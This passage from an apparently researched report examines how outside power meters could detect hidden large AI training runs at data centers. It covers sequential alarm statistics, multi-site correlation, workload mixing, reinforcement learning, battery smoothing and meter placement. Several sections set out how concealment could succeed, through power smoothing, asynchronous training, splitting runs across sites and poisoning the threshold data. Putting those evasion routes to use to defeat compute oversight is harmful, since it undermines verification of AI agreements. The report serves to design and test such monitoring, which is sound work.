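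A related method could improve the detector by adding up the evidence from all possible paths, whereas the tracker uses only the best one. On new simulated recordings, this raised detection from 45 to 61 percent against one of the two strongest approaches to hiding training and from 28 to 36 percent against the other. It still missed most of the windows that the tracker had missed.

### How evidence accumulates over a day

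Large training runs last for weeks, so the verifier can examine more than five minutes of data before deciding whether to raise an alarm. If it raised one whenever a single five-minute window looked suspicious, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant facility, since a day contains 288 windows.

Kimpson and colleagues instead combine all the windows into one running total. The software compares each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. It then calculates a *p-value*, which is roughly the share of those windows that score at least as high:

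p = (1 + number of comparison windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

Next, it converts the p-value into a multiplier, known as an *e-value*:

e = 1 / (2√p)

The running total starts at 1. The software multiplies it by e after every window and raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000.

| Window's score compared with the 5,000 | p-value | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.71 |
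| At the edge of the top quarter | 0.25 | 1 |
| At the edge of the top 1 percent | 0.01 | 5 |
| Higher than all of them | 0.0002 | 35 |

If two successive windows scored higher than all 5,000, the total would reach about 1,250 and trigger an alarm after ten minutes. Five windows at the cutoff for the top 1 percent would raise it to 3,125 after 25 minutes. At a compliant facility, most multipliers are below 1, and the total typically falls to about a tenth of its starting value within an hour.

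The method works like a series of fair bets. At a compliant facility, the multiplier averages 1, so the expected total never grows. Someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars. The false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period is therefore at most 0.1 percent, and the verifier can check the total at any time without increasing that rate. In 2,000 simulated days of compliant operation, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

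The researchers then applied the test to 200 simulated day-long runs under each of the two strongest ways of hiding:

| Time observed | Runs detected when 55% of windows stay hidden | Runs detected when 73% of windows stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 3 hours | 95% | Not reported |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Of the 26 runs (13 percent) that went undetected all day, 25 would probably never be flagged, even with more time, because the total didn't grow on average. Detection varies this much because some runs are much better hidden than others, and the simulation kept each run's normal cadence and background jobs the same all day. If these changed during a real run, the verifier might get another chance to detect it, but the study didn't test this.

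The 0.1 percent limit also depends on the assumption that one window's false alarm doesn't make the next more likely. At a real facility, an ordinary job with a regular power cycle could break this assumption by running for hours. If that job put every window at the edge of the top 1 percent, the verifier would get a false alarm within 25 minutes. The verifier therefore needs comparison windows from the facility itself that cover its ordinary work.

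### Detecting synchronized load at several sites

A developer might divide one training run among several data centers. If their power use rises and falls together, grid measurements could reveal the link. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose a way to detect these shared changes. Their method uses once-per-second power readings from each substation, collected through SCADA, the system utilities use to monitor equipment remotely. It is meant to warn grid operators that several large loads may change their power use at the same time, not to check compliance with an AI agreement.

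The software first subtracts a 30-second moving average from each site's power, which leaves the faster fluctuations. It then measures how strongly the sites' fluctuations correlate over the last 30 seconds and condenses the result into a *Synchronization Index*, the share of all the variation that a single common pattern can explain. Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by the sum of its eigenvalues. For N sites whose power varies equally and whose pairwise correlations are all ρ, it is:

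SI = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

With three sites, the index is 0.33 if they are independent, 0.73 if their correlation is 0.6, and 1 if they move in unison. The software keeps a running sum of how far the index exceeds its usual level, minus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. The same calculation estimates how much each site contributes to the common pattern.

Like the facility study, this one used simulated data. The researchers added three artificial data centers of 200 to 250 megawatts each to a standard 39-node model of the New England grid and simulated 800 seconds of operation. The data centers shared a scheduling system and repeated their training steps about 0.3 times a second. Their 20-second cooling cycle raised the usual index from 0.33 to about 0.52.

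The results were weak. The method flagged 52 percent of the windows that contained synchronized load and wrongly flagged 20.8 percent of the others. Since most windows contained no synchronized load, about 72 percent of the flagged windows were false alarms. It detected five of the 13 episodes, and the ones it missed lasted only 3 to 8 seconds.

Even these figures may be too favorable. Chaudhary and colleagues labeled a window as synchronized if any two sites had a correlation above 0.6, and they calculated that correlation from the same matrix as the index, so the score partly measures whether two summaries of the same data agree. They also assume that power jumps when chips exchange results, whereas the recordings from working systems mostly show it falling. That assumption matters less for the method, because a shared fall would correlate as well as a shared rise.

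The approach appeals to verifiers because utilities already collect the data. One reading a second is too slow for the single-site tracker, but it might be enough to show that the loads at several sites rise and fall together. A verifier would still have to rule out other causes of correlated load, and would need evidence that developers synchronize training across sites closely enough to produce the pattern. Chaudhary and colleagues leave tests on real utility records to future work.

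### What a field test would need

The facility study's detection rates come from simulated recordings, so they can't yet serve as estimates for a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many GPUs with an external meter, but they don't have the hardware. A single chip is not an adequate substitute, because the training cadence changed the power of the A100 they tested by only about 0.4 percent.

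A useful test would place the meter where a verifier could install it, on a rack or at the facility's supply, while a log recorded every job. Meters closer to the chips would have to run at the same time to show how much of the swing in power the power equipment removes. The training runs should include large models with steps of five seconds or more, since the simulation did not cover them. The inference workloads should come from real services under changing demand.

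Without access to a facility, the researchers could still make their simulated loads more realistic by adding together recordings of training sessions. *Characterization of high-resolution AI data center training workloads*, a preprint, describes an open dataset of such recordings from one or more GPU servers, with readings more than once a second. The combined recordings would not show how a real site's power equipment changes the load.

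Setting the threshold may be the hardest part. A comparison set of 5,000 five-minute windows takes more than 17 days to record, and the verifier has to be sure that the facility did no large training run in that time. In an experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detection of one hidden run fell to zero when training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the threshold. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work and still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a simple check with a known training run would not have revealed the fault. The check has to use training that resembles the declared work as closely as a hidden run might.

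A field test also couldn't directly confirm a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent confident that no more than one compliant day in 1,000 triggers an alarm, the researchers would need to observe about 3,000 compliant days without an alarm. That would take more than eight years at one facility, or about 100 days at 30 facilities.

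## Mixed workloads, power smoothing and other sources of ambiguity

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a facility where one job accounted for 90 percent of peak power, but a real data center may run hundreds of jobs behind one meter. A single large training run should still stand out among smaller jobs, because all its chips change power together while the swings of separate jobs partly cancel. But other ordinary loads can produce the same regular swing in power, and equipment installed to protect the grid can remove most of the swing before it reaches the meter.

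### How the swings of separate jobs add up

Suppose N jobs each have a power swing of size a, and their timing is unrelated. At any moment some jobs are above their average power and others are below it. For independent jobs the variances add, so the typical swing in the total is:

√(N × a²) = a × √N

If the same chips all worked on one synchronized job, the swing would be a × N. If the total load is fixed at P and every job swings by a fraction s of its own power, each job contributes a = s × P / N, and the total swing is s × P / √N. The table shows the result for a 100-megawatt load and a 30 percent swing.

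| Equal, independent jobs | Power of each job | Typical swing in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 30 MW |
| 4 | 25 MW | 15 MW |
| 25 | 4 MW | 6 MW |
| 100 | 1 MW | 3 MW |
| 10,000 | 10 kW | 0.3 MW |

The 3 megawatts from 100 jobs would also be harder to recognize than a 3-megawatt swing from one job, because the jobs repeat their steps at different rates. If those rates are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and the verifier's software divides that range into bands 1/16 Hz wide, each band contains about six jobs. The combined swing in each band is about 0.7 megawatts, and no band stands out for long.

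If a single 10-megawatt run replaces ten of those jobs, its power draw swings by 3 megawatts, mostly within one or two bands where the other jobs contribute only about 0.7 megawatts. The software could probably pick it out. But at a 1,000-megawatt site with the same kind of small jobs, the others would contribute about 2.4 megawatts to each band, and the 10-megawatt run would barely be visible. Larger runs can therefore go unnoticed at larger sites.

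Small training jobs are the hardest to detect, but they also take the longest to reach a legal compute threshold. On H100 servers at 40 percent utilization, a 1-megawatt training run would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations.

In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, a line tracker detected every large training run, even when the main job's share of peak power fell to 20 percent. This result may overstate how well the tracker works, because the power freed by the main job went to other training and fine-tuning jobs, and the tracker may have picked up those jobs' cycles instead of the main job's.

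### Combining job scheduling with training steps

*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) simulates both the jobs that come and go at a site and the steps within each job. Jobs arrive at random, more often during the working day, and wait in a queue until enough servers are free. Each job needs between 1 and 256 servers, though most are small. Jobs typically last either about an hour or about half a day.

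During a job, each server draws full power while calculating and idle power while exchanging results. It draws three different levels in between when it is waiting, between steps, or saving a checkpoint. A step usually takes about three seconds, and servers spend about 18 percent of the time exchanging results.

The researchers applied the model to a 10-megawatt site with 2,840 servers. When jobs occupied 60 percent of the servers on average, the site's computers drew 4.7 megawatts, and the standard deviation of their one-minute average power was 1.8 megawatts. Nearly all of this variation came from jobs starting and finishing. One-minute readings therefore mainly reflect how busy the site is, and a busy training cluster may look much like a busy inference service.

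The faster swings depend on how many servers stay in step. If K of a job's B servers follow the same cycle and the rest follow their own, the variance from these cycles is proportional to:

K² + B − K

The standard deviation of a 256-server job's power draw is 256 times that of one server if all the servers fluctuate in step, about 128 times (half as large) if half do, and 16 times if none do.

Synchrony also changes the frequencies at which power varies. In the simulated site, 46 percent of the fast variation lay between 0.2 and 1 Hz when all the servers in each job stayed in step, and 12 percent when none did. Recordings show a similar contrast. Chaudhary and colleagues found less than 4 percent of the variation in this range in six recordings of fine-tuning on single servers, but 30 percent in the rack recording published by Choukse and colleagues. Jobs that fit on one server may therefore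 interfere little with a search for large training runs.

The model fits its reference data well, but its reference for the whole site is another simulation, by Vercellino and colleagues. When the researchers compared the model with measurements from servers with eight H100s, the simulated servers spent 22 percent of their time at low power and the real ones 12 percent. The researchers also say that no public measurement shows what fraction of servers stays synchronized at a full-size facility, and the strength of the training signal depends on that fraction.

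### Whether separate jobs can fall into step

The square-root rule assumes that jobs don't affect one another's timing. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) describes one way they could. Operators often install more servers than the power supply could run at full load, and slow the chips when total demand approaches a cap. The slowdown delays a job that is calculating but has little effect on one that is exchanging results, because that job is waiting for the network. Each job's speed therefore depends on what the others are doing.

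The effect of the cap depends on how quickly it acts. A fast cap slows jobs that are calculating at the same time, which tends to make their calculation phases overlap less. In simulations, this made the total load fluctuate 16 to 35 percent less than it would with independent jobs. If the cap responds more than half a step late (more than two seconds for a four-second step), it can make the phases overlap more.

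The study measures alignment with a number r, the *order parameter*:

r = |(1/N) × Σ e^(iθ_j)|

Here θ_j is job j's position in its cycle, expressed as an angle. The value of r ranges from 0, when the jobs are spread evenly around the cycle, to 1, when they all coincide. Locked jobs produce a swing about r × √N times as large as independent ones. For 100 jobs with an r of 0.5, the factor is 5, so a 3-megawatt swing becomes 15 megawatts. A verifier could then mistake 100 permitted 1-megawatt jobs for a single 50-megawatt run.

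In the simulations, r averaged 0.03 for most delays shorter than half a step and 0.86 for delays between half a step and a full step. Nearly identical jobs, such as many copies of one fine-tuning program, lock most easily. They can lock even when the cap responds within half a step, by forming three evenly spaced groups whose combined power rises and falls three times per step. A varied mix of jobs is harder to synchronize, but it may stay synchronized once a disturbance has aligned the jobs.

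Electrical caps usually act within milliseconds, so Le Roux Tardif expects them not to synchronize jobs. Longer delays could come from controllers that check the load infrequently or from several slow stages in a row. The study includes no data-center measurements. Le Roux Tardif proposes testing the idea by running two jobs under a shared cap, which would also help a verifier decide whether to worry about this kind of false alarm.

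### Ordinary loads that look like training

A regular swing shows that something at the site repeats. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether better software could identify the repeating work as training. They built three classifiers: a sum of several measures of regularity, a logistic regression on eight such measures, and a random forest that used the shape of the power trace instead. All three perfectly separated simulated training from simulated inference.

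The researchers then set each classifier to wrongly flag 1 percent of inference recordings and tested it on seven other simulated loads, using 200 five-minute recordings of each.

| Load | Is it training? | Share of recordings scored as training |
|---|---|---|
| Full training steps whose updates are thrown away | No | 100% |
| Calculation of gradients without updates | No | 97–100% |
| A repeating program unrelated to AI | No | 100% |
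| A power controller that cycles | No | 100% |
| Inference requests that arrive at regular intervals | No | 100% |
| Training that shares the meter equally with other work | Yes | 100% |
| Asynchronous training | Yes | 47–100% |

Every classifier labeled the five non-training loads as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. Kimpson and colleagues explain this more generally by noting that no test based only on power can distinguish two loads with the same power trace. The size of the load doesn't help tell them apart, because different amounts of computation can draw the same power.

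These percentages don't measure how often a real facility would trigger a false alarm. The researchers created three of the five loads from the training model itself, with small changes or none, so the classifiers had little chance of distinguishing them from training. The real rate would depend on how often compliant facilities run such loads, and they seem likely to run three kinds.

**Permitted fine-tuning.** An agreement may allow fine-tuning, or training below some size. A detector that flags such a job has correctly identified training, but the job is not a violation. Power swings also reveal little about a job's size. In Ko and Zhu's model, power falls by 80 percent in each fine-tuning step and by 30 percent in each training step, so a 15-megawatt fine-tuning job produces the same 12-megawatt swing as a 40-megawatt training run. The verifier would need the job's energy use to estimate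 its size, and even then the same energy use could correspond to a wide range of computation.

**Periodic batch inference.** Inference doesn't always depend on users who arrive at random times. A developer may test a model on millions of stored questions, or assign a group of servers only to reading prompts. Under constant demand, these servers repeat much the same calculation and data transfer, which Kimpson and colleagues expect could resemble a training cycle. The operator could declare the job's start and end times so that the verifier can check whether the power swing starts and stops with the job. A match would support the explanation, but re-running part of the job would be stronger evidence.

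**Power controllers.** Kimpson and colleagues tested an A100 that had a power-management cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied, but not when it was idle or its load was constant. This should matter less at a large site. If 10,000 chips each had an independent 30-watt cycle, the cycles would mostly cancel, leaving a total swing of about 3 kilowatts. A synchronized 30 percent swing in the same number of 700-watt chips would be 2.1 megawatts. The controller in the classifier test had a far larger cycle, at 30 percent of peak power. A cycle that large would probably require one controller acting on many chips, such as the shared cap in Le Roux Tardif's model.

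A verifier could list the frequency bands of known cycles at each facility and ignore them, as astronomers do with electrical interference in gravitational-wave detectors. Making the list requires access to the equipment, and the software would also ignore any training run whose cadence fell in a listed band.

### Reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement learning* combines inference and training in one job. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next set. Reinforcement learning is now a routine stage in training language models that work through a problem before answering, so a verifier should expect to encounter it.

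The power trace depends on how the developer arranges the work. Suppose all the chips generate answers for 90 seconds and then perform ten three-second training steps. The meter would show a fairly steady load during generation, followed by 30 seconds of regular swings. The full cycle repeats every two minutes, or at about 0.008 Hz, which is far below the range that the line tracker searches. The training steps repeat at 0.33 Hz, just inside the range, but are present only a quarter of the time. Because the tracker averages its score over the whole recording, the long stretches of generation would lower the score. Scoring shorter segments would help, but it would also give noise more chances to produce a high score.

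Developers can also generate answers on some chips while other chips update the model. If a 100-megawatt job used 75 megawatts for generation and 25 for training, a 30 percent swing in training power would be 7.5 megawatts. The line tracker might detect that swing, but the reading would look like a large inference service running beside a modest training job, and an agreement might permit both. Generation times vary with the length of the answers, so training steps may pause at irregular intervals.

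Neither Kimpson and colleagues nor Chaudhary and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning, so their results may not apply to it. A current probe on a single chip might do better, since reinforcement learning includes the weight updates that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier looks for. But a five-second recording made during generation would not capture any of these updates.

An agreement would also have to define how much of this work counts as training. Generation is done here to improve the model, but it uses the same kind of calculation as answering users, so a power meter can't show whether an answer went to a customer or into the next training step. If generation accounts for three-quarters of the energy, a rule that counts only the updates could give a very different total for the same run than a rule that counts everything.

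### Training with infrequent synchronization

Some training methods don't synchronize all their chips at every step. In one, several groups of chips each train their own copy of a model for many steps and then combine the results. The chips within each group still synchronize at every step, so each group produces the usual power swing.

Suppose ten groups draw 10 megawatts each, and each group's power swings by 30 percent, or 3 megawatts. If the groups drift relative to one another, their combined swing is typically 3 × √10, or about 9.5 megawatts, compared with 30 megawatts for a single synchronized run. That signal is still large, and it should be fairly concentrated in frequency if all the groups run the same program on the same hardware. If the groups combine their results every 100 steps and each step takes three seconds, the whole load may also dip about once every five minutes. A checkpoint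 could cause a similar dip, so the dip alone wouldn't show that the groups were combining results.

The signal would be much weaker if servers worked independently. The combined power of the 10,000 servers in a 100-megawatt run, at 10 kilowatts each, would then swing by about 0.3 megawatts.

The asynchronous run in the classifier test was an easier case than a run in which thousands of servers each follow their own timing. Its cadence drifted and its steps began at irregular times, but the entire simulated load still switched between high and low power together. The random forest, which used the shape of the trace instead of measures of its regularity, detected the run in 100 percent of recordings, while the other two classifiers detected it in 47 and 59 percent. These rates are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would detect a run whose servers are not synchronized.

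Kimpson and colleagues describe synchronous training as typical of frontier models but don't count how many runs are synchronous. Their description is plausible, given the drawbacks of asynchronous methods. Splitting a run across separate data centers would be a greater problem for the verifier, because each site's meter would show only a smaller, ordinary-looking run.

### Power smoothing as ordinary grid engineering

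Grid operators want data centers to smooth their load whether or not anyone is monitoring them for training. Jensen and colleagues note that even fast gas turbines can change their output by only about 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, while a large training run can cut its demand by more than that in less than a second. They say some proposed data centers have been denied because of the instability that training could cause.

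*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) summarizes recent guidance from NERC, which lists smoothing software, smoothing on the chips and storage in the racks as possible remedies for power fluctuations. The guidance also suggests that requirements for connecting to the grid could limit how much a load's power may vary, with different limits at different frequencies. Smoothing equipment is therefore not evidence that an operator is hiding anything.

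#### Storage at the rack

Jensen and colleagues built EasyRider, which sits between a rack and the cables that supply its row. Capacitors and inductors absorb the shortest changes in the rack's power demand. For longer changes, a battery charges when demand falls and discharges when it rises, so the power drawn from the supply changes gradually. The prototype can deliver 10 kilowatts, much less than a modern AI rack needs. In a test with the published training trace, it kept changes in supply power below 10 percent of the rated power per second.

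Its control rule acts as a filter. The fraction of a swing at frequency f that remains on the supply side is approximately:

1 / √(1 + (2πf / β)²)

The setting β is the permitted rate of change, which was 0.1 per second in the prototype. Applied to a 100-megawatt site with a 30-megawatt swing, the formula gives these results:

| Cadence | Fraction remaining | Swing at an outside meter |
|---|---|---|
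| One cycle every 22 seconds | 33% | 10 MW |
| One cycle every 6 seconds | 9.5% | 2.9 MW |
| One cycle per second | 1.6% | 0.5 MW |

Smoothing would weaken the signal most at the fastest training cadences, but what remains might be detectable, because smoothing every rack's power also reduces the random fluctuations of inference. The line tracker compares each frequency with its neighbors, so the training line could still stand out until it became weaker than the meter's noise or the fluctuations of unsmoothed equipment, such as pumps. Kimpson and colleagues don't report detection rates with a filter like this one, and they didn't model storage large enough to flatten the load completely.

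Cost is unlikely to prevent operators from using such equipment. The parts for the prototype cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, equipping 100 megawatts of racks would cost $35 million. Jensen and colleagues estimate that the equipment costs less than 1.25 percent of the price of a modern AI rack, and they expect the batteries to last about ten years or more.

#### Storage for a whole site

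You et al. place the storage at the site's grid connection instead. Their design combines a battery that can supply 30 megawatts for 14 minutes with a supercapacitor that can supply 15 megawatts for 12 seconds. The battery handles slow changes in load and the supercapacitor handles fast ones. A battery alone left large spikes when the workload changed, because it couldn't respond quickly enough.

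The researchers simulated seven 50-megawatt data centers on a 140-node model of the grid in the northeast of North America. Adding storage designed only to protect generators cut the largest disturbance to any generator's frequency from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz. The controller was given the exact load for the next 0.64 seconds, so a real system might do less well. But the simulation shows that such storage could also remove much of the pattern that a verifier would look for at the grid connection.

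Smoothing has much less effect on a monthly energy total. The battery in this design stores 7 megawatt-hours, while a steady 50-megawatt load uses 36,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days. Ending the month with the battery full rather than empty would change the total by about 0.02 percent. Charging losses would add somewhat more, and the verifier would have to subtract them.

### Where to put the meter

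A verifier can recover the training pattern if the meter is between the smoothing equipment and the chips. The right position depends on the smoothing method.

| Smoothing method | Location | Where a meter could still record the swing |
|---|---|---|
| Battery for the whole site | Grid connection | Any supply to the rows or racks |
| Battery for each rack | Between the rack and its row | On the rack's side of the battery |
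| Capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 system | The rack's power supplies | At most meters, because they absorb only changes of up to about 60 milliseconds |
| Extra calculations during pauses | The chips | Possibly nowhere, because the chips themselves draw steadier power |

With site-level storage, the verifier could add one meter to the storage equipment instead of metering every row. A battery that flattens a training load has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the battery's power flow would therefore contain the cadence of those steps. Adding that flow to the grid reading would also reconstruct the original load, provided the two meters kept accurate time.

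Rack-level storage requires many more instruments. A 100-megawatt site with 100-kilowatt racks has 1,000 racks. The verifier might not need to meter them all to detect a large run, since every rack in a synchronous run should show the same cadence. If a run occupied 100 racks, a random sample of 30 racks would include at least one from the run about 96 percent of the time. This works only if the operator can't influence which racks the verifier meters. The verifier would also have to change the sample or make it large enough to estimate how many racks belonged to the run.

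Moving the meter doesn't solve the problem of extra calculations. Some smoothing software runs unneeded matrix multiplications on the chips when their power would otherwise fall. These use energy, so an energy-based estimate would include operations that contributed nothing to the model. Jensen and colleagues found that EasyRider used 19 percent less energy than this method in a test on two older GPUs. That gives operators a financial reason to prefer batteries, although the savings in a large modern system could be quite different.

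Meters closer to the servers would also have to be installed downstream of equipment that the operator owns and services, so tampering would be harder to rule out than with a meter at the grid connection.

### Activities and their likely readings

The table assumes an outside meter that reports several times a second. The descriptions are typical patterns, and a particular site may differ.

| Activity | Likely reading | What it could be confused with |
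|---|---|---|
| One large synchronous training run | A strong, regular swing that lasts for days or weeks | Batch inference, a large fine-tuning job, or another repeating program |
| Many small training jobs | Weak swings at many frequencies, with slow changes as jobs start and finish | Inference for users |
| Permitted fine-tuning | A regular and possibly deep swing, usually for a shorter time | A larger training run |
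| Many similar jobs that have fallen into step | One strong swing, possibly at a multiple of the step cadence | A single large training run |
| Inference for users | Irregular fluctuations and often a daily rise and fall | Many small jobs, or training behind smoothing equipment |
| Periodic batch inference | A regular swing while the batch runs | Training or fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning | Steady periods between bursts of regular swings, or both at once | Inference beside a small training job |
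| Training with infrequent synchronization | Several overlapping swings and occasional shared dips | Several separate training jobs |
| Independent power controllers on the chips | A weak cycle, near 0.4 Hz on the A100 tested | A small training job with slow steps |
| Training behind power smoothing | A nearly steady load with little change in total energy | Steady inference or other continuous computing |
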